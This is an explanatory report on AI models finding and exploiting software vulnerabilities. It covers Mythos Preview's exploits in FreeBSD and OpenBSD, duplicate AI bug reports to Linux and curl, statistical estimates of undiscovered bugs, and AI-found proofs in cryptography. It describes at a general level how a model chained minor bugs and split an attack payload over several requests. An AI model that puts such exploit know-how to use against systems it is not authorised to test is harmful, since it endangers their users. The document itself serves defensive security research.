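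Mozilla's figures have the same problem. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The first increase came before Mozilla used Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits the later increase to better models and better ways of running them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. On the other hand, Opus 4.6 had already found some of the bugs in Firefox, which left fewer for Mythos Preview to find.

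Carlini and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They ran three models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each run. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes, nearly all in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview caused 595 in those grades and took complete control of ten programs, which neither older model did. Mythos Preview therefore caused a little over twice as many crashes in the same number of runs, while several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. If the two measures are comparable, much of the partners' gain came from extra effort and better scaffolds. However, crashes are only a rough stand-in for vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview may have used more tokens in each run.

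The best-known sceptical evidence came from AISLE, a startup with its own AI system for finding bugs. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function in which Mythos Preview had found the 17-year-old flaw, along with some context, such as that one value came from the network. All eight spotted the flaw, including a model that costs 11 cents per million tokens. Results were far more uneven on the OpenBSD bug, which depends on a subtle overflow, in which the difference between two numbers becomes too large for the computer to store correctly. Only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of events.

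Two days after the announcement, Fort added a test that a critic had suggested. He gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the corrected version, three times each.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the corrected code as safe | Fort's grade on the OpenBSD bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
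| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the experiment to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay about the sceptics' arguments, objects that the cheap models had received detailed hints about where to look and what to look for.

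A rough calculation shows why a model that raises many false alarms has trouble finding the right place. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and only one has a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function and also flags two-thirds of the sound ones would report 667 functions, 666 of them wrongly. The true rate of false alarms would probably be lower, because a newly repaired function still looks a lot like a flawed one. Even at 5%, there would be about 50 false alarms for one real bug.

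Fort accepts this point and concludes that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which has to choose where to look and filter the results. He also says his experiments don't show that cheap models can find and exploit the bug unaided. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he argued that critics had confused these small tests with AISLE's full system, which he says matches and sometimes beats Mythos Preview at finding new bugs in heavily audited software. By April AISLE had found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities, including 15 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

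Two other sources support the view that finding bugs was not a new ability. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a separate test by the company Vidoc, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 50,000 sources, found that AI agents could discover, prove and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help by October 2025. Within months, models with public parameters could discover and prove them too.

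Anthropic's method gave Mythos Preview more help than an unaided search would, but less than Fort's experiment gave its models. Each copy of Mythos Preview started from a single file, so it did not have to search the whole program. But Claude had ordered the files without knowing where the bugs were, whereas Fort knew which function to pick. Giving an older model the same list of files and the same budget would be a fairer comparison than giving a cheap model the function that contains the bug. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for the OpenBSD or FreeBSD searches.

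The evidence for a new ability is much stronger for exploits. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw let an attacker send only about 300 at a time. Mythos Preview split the attack over several requests. Fort gave the cheap models the same problem, and none suggested this. Some suggested other ways around the limit, which he did not test. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to turn single flaws into complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most.

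Skill at writing exploits also helps with finding bugs, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This may be the main practical advance in discovery. Outside firms or Anthropic checked 1,752 of the serious bugs that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software, and 90.6% were real. That rate is partly due to the filtering in Anthropic's scaffold, so it can't be compared directly with Fort's 12 false alarms in 18 runs. But fewer false alarms let the same number of engineers deal with many more reports, even if an older model could have found most of the same flaws.

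### Overlap and sharing

Most of the teams' work was complementary. AISI measured attacks on whole networks, Anthropic's red team looked at public software, and the partners searched code that outsiders often can't read. Mythos Preview also did not replace other ways of searching. Of the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed in April, about 115 came from outside reports, other AI models, and older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Some findings repeated. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, both saw the model combine minor bugs into a serious attack, as Anthropic's red team had. Because each was working on different code, this is better evidence of a general ability than further runs on Linux would have been. Neither AISI, the red team, nor the partners published a test against a network with active defenders.

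Sharing was harder because describing an unrepaired bug also helps attackers exploit it. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found by 7 April had no fix yet, so Carlini and colleagues described only a small fraction of them. For each of about fifteen documents on bugs and attacks that they could not yet publish, they gave a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. When Anthropic releases the full reports, readers can check them against the hashes to confirm that the company already had them in April. Until then, the hashes are no evidence of what the documents contain or whether the bugs are real.

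Bug fixes soon fell behind discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious open-source bugs to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Duplicate reports add to maintainers' workload, and Mozilla's system checks new finds against known bugs before engineers see them.

Teams can share methods more safely than bugs. Anthropic gave qualifying customers the scaffold and instructions that it and its partners had developed, and Cisco published a specification for building a system like its own. Mozilla released twelve of its bug reports early, and Fort published his full transcripts. These materials let other teams start from what already works. The published accounts contain much less about what failed, apart from Mozilla's remarks on blocked attacks and the result for curl.

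On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. Anthropic and its partners could still look for bugs with the new model, but they don't have AISI's record of how rival companies' models performed on the same ranges.

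## Many searchers, the same software bugs: Linux and Samba

The partners in Project Glasswing mostly searched their own code, so they rarely found the same bug. But the Linux kernel's source code is public, and anyone with an AI tool can search it. People can report vulnerabilities to a private mailing list, where experienced developers check the reports and pass them on to the maintainers of the affected code. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* cites figures from Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer. The list received five to ten reports a day by March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Tarreau considered most of them solid finds.

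### Duplicate reports

Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, complained in his notes on a test version of Linux 7.1 that people with similar tools kept reporting the same flaws. Maintainers were spending time on duplicates and on pointing reporters to fixes made weeks earlier. According to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, he advised anyone who finds a bug with AI to assume someone else has found it too, and to add something useful, such as a patch. Reporting bugs to a private list makes the problem worse, because reporters can't see what others have sent.

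Developers of other software described the same thing in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 thread on a public security mailing list. Douglas Bagnall, who works on Samba, a program that lets Linux and Windows machines share files, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had seen several independent groups report one issue while it was still secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

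Bagnall's figure is a rough impression from one project, but the maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, had the same experience. In April 2026 they received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a blog post by curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg. He could tell that most reporters used AI, partly because he kept getting very detailed duplicates that people could not have written by hand.

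Duplicates also occur within a single programme. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates (23%) among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public register of Glasswing finds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

### The cost of triage

Somebody has to triage each report by reading it, deciding whether the bug is real and serious, and comparing it with earlier ones. In slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that this takes hours to days per issue. Good reports take longer than bad ones, because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an obvious fabrication but has to think about a polished, technically correct report. Fixing the bug is usually quick. If each kernel report took only two hours, five to ten a day would require 10 to 20 hours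 of work.

Scanning for bugs costs far less than reviewing the results. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in API fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company priced at $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan. The company has an interest in making such scans look expensive, but its estimate depends mainly on the half hour per finding, which is short by Stenberg's standards.

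Many reports never lead to a fix. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed only 5–26% of the bugs that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58–94% in programmes that selected their reports or were part of the developers' own workflow. The programmes differed in many other ways, so bulk reporting may not fully explain the gap.

Bug bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, have begun to filter duplicates automatically. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne has AI agents close clear-cut duplicates, and that Immunefi has a tool that can flag a duplicate before the researcher submits it. The developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, require researchers to destroy one unit of the currency for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. This fee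 discourages careless reports, but an honest researcher can't know whether somebody else has already reported the bug.

### Repetition as confirmation

Bagnall also said that the invalid reports to Samba were so far "all invalid in their own ways". If searchers tend to find the same real bugs but make different mistakes, a second report of a bug is evidence that the first was right.

The security company Snyk tested a version of this idea in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Its researchers had AI models scan small JavaScript programs five times under identical conditions and compared the results with those of Snyk's conventional scanner. The models matched 158 of the scanner's findings at least once, and 134 of these matches (85%) appeared in all five runs. The models also reported about 161 findings that the scanner did not. Only 14% of these appeared in every run, and half appeared just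 once.

About half of all 319 findings matched the scanner's, compared with 85% of the roughly 157 that appeared in every run. Recurrence was therefore a useful filter, although some of the unmatched findings may have been real bugs that the scanner missed. The researchers also counted a finding as different if its line number changed, which may have made the unmatched findings look less stable than they were.

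Agreement between models is still weaker evidence than a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the bug. Fort's cheap models often reported a flaw in FreeBSD code that had already been fixed, so several people using those models could easily have confirmed one another's mistake. The kernel developers ask for a reproducer with every security report. Once they have one that works, a second report barely increases their confidence that the bug is real.

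### Bugs that others can find

Duplicate reports also show that other people can find the bug, which a reproducer can't show. In coordinated disclosure, the usual practice, the finder gives the maintainers a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a fix before publishing the details. This period of secrecy, called an embargo, makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the bug in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held, publicly unknown vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, a given bug has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days.

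If other groups instead find a given bug independently once a month on average, the chance that none finds it in 90 days is e⁻³, or about 5%. Bagnall's and Kroah-Hartman's accounts suggest that many AI-found bugs are closer to this case, although a count of duplicate reports and a yearly rate for hoarded vulnerabilities measure different things.

The kernel developers have changed their rules accordingly. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* says that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, because several researchers regularly find the same bug at about the same time, "often on the same day". Reporters still may not publish the reproducer, because doing so would save attackers some work.

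Bagnall argued for coordination on the grounds that language models also make it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, so it matters more than before that everyone installs the fix at the same time. The rule may also be too broad for bugs found by the strongest models, because a bug that only one restricted model can find is worth keeping secret for a while. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers gave three other models the files that contained six bugs from Mythos Preview's public record. GPT-5.5 found two of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are a small sample, though, and thousands of people searching with different prompts would find more.

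The absence of duplicates is less informative. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* describes how the security company Echo gave the same three open-source packages to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a model with public parameters. The models reported 121 distinct potential flaws. All three reported one of these, exactly two models reported each of 20 others, and only one model reported each of the remaining 100. Echo's researcher Yuval Saggie pointed out that a defender who uses one model might miss a flaw that an attacker finds and exploits with another.

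### How much extra searchers add

If n independent searchers each find a bug with probability p, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose now that for a share ρ of bugs all the searchers succeed or fail together, as if they were one searcher, and that for the rest they work independently. The chance of finding a bug is then

ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

In this simple model, ρ is also the correlation between any two searchers' results. The table uses p = 20%.

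| Searchers | Chance that someone finds the bug, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 20% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 60% | 20% |

With ρ = 0.5, going from 10 to 50 searchers adds only about 5 percentage points. No number of searchers gets past 60%, but a different search method could.

Echo's three models had few findings in common, which seems to contradict the kernel developers' experience. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports similarly low agreement between commercial tools. Many of those findings may have been false alarms, which seldom repeat. The number of searchers could also explain the difference. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of finding a given bug, any two of them will share only about 2% of their finds. But together they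 will find 87% of the bugs, and 69% of those will be reported by more than one person. Far more than 100 people probably search Linux for bugs. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organisations credited in public vulnerability records for all software in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier.

Many duplicates can therefore turn up even when any two searchers find few of the same bugs, so duplicates alone can't show whether people are using the same tool or whether a large crowd has found most of the bugs.

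### HoF-Bench

A benchmark with a known set of bugs can measure what share of them repeated searches find. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) uses 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE, Fort's company, had found with its own AI system in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. In July, the researchers tested whether ten cheap models could find them again.

For each bug, the researchers gave the model the vulnerable version of the code and named one to seven files to examine, but didn't tell it what was wrong. The model looked for flaws, and a separate stage discarded its weak findings. A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra, then compared the remaining findings with the official description of the bug. A finding counted only if it matched the description's code path, cause, attack condition and impact. Each model made four passes over all 95 bugs, once with a security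 briefing that a model had written about the code beforehand and once without. The table gives the results with the briefing.

| Search | Total passes | Bugs found, of 95 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna, the best model, four times | 4 | 65 | $128 |
| The four best models, once each | 4 | 68 on average | Not given |
| Three inexpensive models | 12 | 70 | $66 |
| All ten models, four times each | 40 | 84 | Not given |

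Repeating the search with the same model added roughly 12 to 20 bugs between the first and fourth passes, far fewer than independent passes would have added. On average, a single pass found 68% of what the same model found in four. GPT-5.6 luna found 65 of the 95 bugs in four passes. If that average held for it, one pass would find about 44 of the 95, or 47%, and four independent passes at that rate would find about 87, or 92%.

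Some of this shortfall arises because some bugs are harder than others. Simecek and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model from test theory, in which the chance of finding a bug depends on the scanner's strength and the bug's difficulty. The model fitted the data much better when they let repeated passes on the same bug tend to succeed or fail together than when they treated the passes as independent. A scanner that misses a bug once is therefore more likely to miss it again than its strength and the bug's difficulty would predict.

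Different models also missed some of the same bugs. Over four passes with the briefing, the average model found 54% of the bugs. If the models had been independent and the bugs equally hard, the expected number of bugs found by all ten models would have been 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten would have been 0.04. In fact, all ten found the same 21 bugs and missed the same 11.

Nine of the 11 bugs that every model missed were in C, the language of OpenSSL, curl and most of the Linux kernel. The median model found 81% of the bugs in JavaScript code but only 31% of those in C. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a bug in C is often spread over many parts of the program, outside the files the model was examining. If they are right, an eleventh model in the same scaffold would probably miss most of the same bugs, and a scaffold that lets the model explore the whole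 program might help more than adding another model.

The gain from mixing models is less certain than it looks in the table. The mix found 68 bugs and GPT-5.6 luna alone found 65, a small difference next to luna's 95% interval of 56 to 73, and the researchers chose the four best models after seeing their scores. However, the other three models in the mix were all weaker than luna, so the mix should have done worse than luna unless the models had complementary strengths. The cost comparison is stronger, since the three inexpensive models found more bugs for about half the money. Simecek and colleagues also cite an earlier AISLE study in which reaching a set reliability cost $41 with repeated runs of the strongest model and under $1 with a mix of cheap ones.

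These results also show that repetition is of limited use for confirming bugs. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, it missed that bug in at least one of four identical passes. Keeping only the findings that recurred every time would therefore discard most of the real ones. Findings recurred much more often in Snyk's test, probably because its programs were small and a conventional scanner could find its reference bugs.

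All the researchers worked for or with AISLE, and the benchmark contains only bugs that AISLE's AI had found, so it leaves out bugs that AI systems tend to miss. The models may have seen some of the bugs in training, because the records are public. The judge and five of the ten models come from OpenAI, so the judge might favour reports written in a familiar style. And since the models were given the right files, the scores are weak evidence of how well they can find a bug in a whole program. AISLE has published the data so that others can check the selection and the scoring.

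### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

Nobody knows the total number of bugs in real software, but testers can estimate it with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch estimates the share of the whole population that they caught the first time. Software testers can use two teams instead of two catches.

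Suppose that one team finds 60 bugs and another finds 50, and that 30 bugs are on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50 bugs, or 60%. If the second team's list is a fair sample of all the bugs, the first team found about 60% of those too, so the total is

N = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the teams have seen 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 bugs, so about 20 remain.

Now suppose there really are 100 bugs but both teams use the same model, which raises the overlap to 45. The formula gives 60 × 50 / 45, or about 67. The teams have found 65 different bugs, so they would conclude that only 2 remain when 35 do. Because they used the same model, the teams found fewer bugs between them and became more confident that they had found nearly all of them.

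Two teams can get this estimate wrong even if they work separately. Suppose half of the 100 bugs are easy and each team finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each team finds 10%. Each team then finds 50 bugs, and about 41 of these overlap (81% of the 50 easy ones and 1% of the 50 hard ones). The formula gives a total of 61 bugs. The teams have seen 59, so the estimate is again that 2 remain, when the true number is 41. The gap between JavaScript and C in HoF-Bench is a milder example of this difference in difficulty.

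*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these ideas to fuzzing by treating software testing as species discovery. Each input the fuzzing tool generates is like an animal an ecologist catches in a rainforest, and the behaviour it triggers in the program is its species. The species seen only once or twice are the most useful for estimating what is still missing, because the missing species must be rarer still. Böhme tested such estimates on six programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate, with errors that shrank as testing went on.

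One of the standard estimates from ecology, by the statistician Anne Chao, needs only two counts. Suppose that people report each of N bugs at the same average rate λ, independently of one another. The expected numbers of bugs with no report, one report and two reports are

f₀ = N·e^(−λ), f₁ = N·λ·e^(−λ), f₂ = N·(λ²/2)·e^(−λ)

Dividing f₁² by 2f₂ cancels λ and leaves N·e^(−λ), so

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

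Suppose, in line with Bagnall's estimate, that a project has received valid reports of 30 bugs, 20 reported once and 10 reported twice. The formula gives 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 bugs that nobody has reported yet. A related formula, by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next valid report describes a new bug by dividing the number of bugs reported once by the total number of valid reports, which here gives 20 / 40, or 50%.

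Chao's estimate is a minimum when some bugs are harder to find than others, for the same reason that the two-team formula gave too low a total. But two other features of bug reports push the estimate too high. Maintainers fix bugs, so a bug that would have drawn five reports may get only one, whereas biologists return fish to the water, where they can be caught again. False alarms also look like rare species because few people report the same one.

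Echo's data show how much false alarms can inflate the estimate. For three searches, the formula becomes f₁² / (3f₂). With 100 flaws reported by one model and 20 by two, it gives an estimate of about 167 undiscovered flaws. But when Echo put 55 serious findings through an automatic test, 13 failed. If the same share of the 100 flaws reported by one model were false and all those reported by two were real, 76 of the 100 would remain and the estimate would drop to about 96. Maintainers should therefore apply these formulas only to bugs they have confirmed.

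### Whether the bugs are running out

Public records don't show that searchers have found most of the bugs in software in general, though a growing share of duplicate reports could be a sign of this. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new vulnerability records from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. In the code they could date, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, and the researchers saw no sign that the bugs were running out.

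Alexei Starovoitov leads work on the part of the Linux kernel that runs small sandboxed programs. In November, Torvalds passed on his claim that fixes there were coming in faster than new reports. Torvalds wrote that the tide might be starting to turn, though he thought most other areas had not reached that point. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), which quotes his remarks, also describes a kernel developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, who was cutting back on reviewing other people's changes because of the volume of AI-generated work.

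If maintainers fix bugs faster than new reports arrive, the backlog shrinks, but they still do not know how many undiscovered bugs remain. Fewer new reports could mean that few bugs are left or that today's tools have found all they can, and running the same tools again would not show which. Maintainers would learn more by searching last year's version of the code with a method that nobody has used on it. If that search found mostly bugs that they had since fixed, they would have good reason to think that few remained.

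## Two teams, one model, the same proof

Researchers also learn what a model can do by giving it open problems, whose answers it can't have memorised because nobody has found them. Mathematicians or a computer can check any proof it produces. In July 2026 two teams gave the same open problem in quantum cryptography to the same new model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They submitted papers with the same result on 23 July, 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. Neither team knew of the other, according to *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, an account by the University of California, Santa Barbara.

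### The unclonable bit

No one can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this fact to protect a message from a thief who expects to get the key later. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) describes the problem as a game. A sender encrypts a message in a group of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. A thief without the key intercepts the qubits, can manipulate them in any way, and divides the result between two accomplices, Bob and Charlie, who can't communicate from then on. Both then learn the key, and they win if both can read the message. With an ordinary encrypted file they would always win, because the thief could give each of them a copy.

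If the message is a single bit, Bob and Charlie can win half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, so a good scheme keeps their success rate very close to 50%. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern version of this problem in 2019, and every scheme since had a drawback. Some relied on idealised assumptions or needed quantum keys. One gave Bob and Charlie an advantage that shrank only slowly as the number of qubits grew, and another took impractically long to encrypt a message.

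In the scheme that both teams used, the key tells the receiver how to measure each qubit: in one of three ways, called X, Y and Z, or not at all. The sender prepares the qubits so that the combined results give the message. A thief without the key doesn't know which measurements to make, and a wrong one destroys information. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proved that with n qubits

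P(Bob and Charlie both read the bit) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · √(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

With 18 qubits, they can do at most 0.1 percentage points better than guessing. Ananth and Sahai used half as many keys, and their proof allows an advantage about 1.4 times as large.

The difficulty lies in the link between Bob's success and Charlie's. Let p_B and p_C be the probabilities that each of them reads the bit correctly, and d the probability that their answers differ. Then

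P(both correct) = (p_B + p_C − d)/2

Suppose the thief flips a coin, sends all the qubits to either Bob or Charlie, and leaves the other to guess. Each is right 75% of the time, which looks like a serious leak, but their answers differ half the time, so both are right only 50% of the time. A proof therefore has to show that Bob and Charlie can't both do well without often disagreeing. Both teams' proofs do this by giving more weight to the cases in which Bob and Charlie agree.

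### Two ways of running Sol Ultra

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had heard the question at the same talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and was surprised it was still open.

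Ragavan worked closely with Sol Ultra, which by default coordinates four agents in parallel. He let it run for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. In the first few rounds, the agents could show only that Bob and Charlie's chance of winning stayed below constants clearly above 50%. Ragavan pushed them to look for a proof with simpler tools, and they found a complete one in the sixth round, after about 12 hours of running time.

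Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth, a professor at UC Santa Barbara. They based their scaffold on a UCLA system in which models pursue possible solutions and criticise them. They also drew on a prompt OpenAI had published two weeks earlier, after its model proved a well-known 1970s conjecture about graphs (networks of points and lines). The mathematician Noga Alon told Scientific American that this proof was surprisingly short. Ananth and Sahai write that Sol Ultra produced the construction and all the main ideas of their own proof, which they then refined and verified.

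Ragavan compared the papers and found the proofs "essentially identical" apart from one lemma, or intermediate result. Ananth and Sahai proved the lemma using the fact that the possible measurements are mathematically perpendicular to one another, while Ragavan used the pattern of which measurements disturb each other.

Yao-Ting Lin, a student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's, discovered the overlap. Ragavan sent him a draft on the same day Lin heard about the other proof in a meeting with Ananth, and Lin put the teams in touch before either paper was public. The teams later merged their work, and the joint version, *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), came out in November.

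### Evidence about the model

Ananth and Sahai's workflow led to nearly the same proof as Ragavan's, without his directions, which is good evidence that the ability lies in Sol Ultra and not in one team's prompting. Someone who had read only Ragavan's paper could reasonably have credited his steering, because the agents had made slow progress until he pushed them towards simpler tools.

However, the workflows may have differed less than the news reports suggest. In the joint paper, the three researchers describe both as "extended conversations" with the model. All three are cryptographers who could recognise a promising partial result, so the two proofs don't show what Sol Ultra would do for a beginner. Nobody knows how many other people gave the question to a model and got nothing, so the two successes don't show how reliably a model can find the proof either.

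The gap of 3 hours and 18 minutes is mostly luck. Ragavan said the idea had formed two weeks and a day earlier, and two teams finishing at random times within a fortnight would be that close only about 2% of the time. The more important fact is that both teams finished within weeks of the talk, on a problem specialists had worked on for years.

The evidence that Sol Ultra can invent a new scheme is much weaker. Just before posting, Ananth remembered having seen their construction somewhere. *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption* (2026), by Pierre Botteron, Broadbent and four others, had appeared in a journal on 8 July. A first version had been online since 2024, so the model may well have seen it in training. Ananth and Sahai therefore call their construction "not new". Broadbent told Scientific American that, in hindsight, it was an obvious thing to look into.

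Ragavan sees a larger difference between the schemes. The older one uses only measurements that all disturb one another, and n qubits allow at most 2n + 1 of these. Its designers conjectured an advantage of 1/(2√K) for K keys and verified this for up to 17 keys. Even if the conjecture is true, cutting the advantage to 0.1 percentage points would take 250,000 keys and about 125,000 qubits, compared with 18 qubits for the new scheme. Ragavan adds that his proof doesn't seem to settle the older conjecture. Sol Ultra's contribution was therefore to prove that a much larger set of keys makes the scheme secure.

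An open problem also works as a clean test only once, because later models can find the solution in their training data or online. In August, Coladangelo, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Unclonable encryption from BB84 states*, obtained a related result from GPT-5.6 Ultra "after a few interactions". They used an older type of encoding with only two kinds of measurement, and had previously shown that the most direct scheme of this type can't bring the advantage down fast enough. But their prompts included both July papers, so the result is better evidence of how quickly a model can build on a published proof than of what it can do without one.

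### Two companies, one conjecture

Teams using different models can also reach the same result. In late November Anthropic published a proof that VP and VNP, two classes of computational problems, are different, and OpenAI published its own about four hours later. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, this settled a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. Both proofs show that no efficient procedure can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, for large tables. Both companies had a computer check their proofs.

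*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the two companies' proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The two proofs from Sol Ultra were much more alike. We would expect this if teams using the same model search more similarly than teams using different models, but two pairs of proofs are very little evidence. The four-hour gap is also hard to interpret, because a company that already has a proof can publish it as soon as a rival does.

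### The elliptic-curve seeds

Sometimes outsiders can check a model's answer but can't test the model. In October an unreleased version of Claude found the origin of some numbers behind ECDSA, a widely used standard for digital signatures. ECDSA relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and the US government adopted a set of them in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the "seed" number that helps define each curve but never explained where the seeds came from, so some people suspected a hidden weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best-known theory, from longtime NSA employee Jerry Solinas, who recalled that the seeds came from a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

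According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked the model how the NSA had generated the seeds and gave it no hints. The model dropped the joke theory early and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s. It wrote a program that compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, a sign of a generator called lrand48.

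The model then ran the generator backwards to find its starting values. All ten were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. Only about 7% of the possible starting values correspond to a time in the 1990s, so ten random values would all fall in that decade about once in 200 billion tries. The whole search took less than half an hour.

Valsorda (2026), who had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He wrote his own program, started the generator at the recovered times and got the published seeds. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997. About half of the seeds that seem valid never appeared in the standard, and nobody has explained why. Valsorda calculated that even if the NSA could choose the time freely, it would have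 had far too few options to aim for a hypothetical small class of weak curves.

His program shows where the seeds came from, but not whether the model needed only half an hour and no hints, since outsiders can't run the model. Both teams working on unclonable encryption used a model that OpenAI sells, so other customers can try the problem themselves. People looking for the source of the seeds had concentrated on the joke sentence because they all knew the same story, but there was no sentence to find, so more searchers would not have helped.

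### Why teams choose the same problem

The economist Richard Nelson's 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* considers a developer who can't yet tell which of several designs is best. Taking several designs through an early stage can save money if that stage is cheap and teaches the developer a lot. The benefit depends on real differences between the designs. An attempt with a model like Sol Ultra is cheap, but two teams that use the same model may in effect be testing the same design twice.

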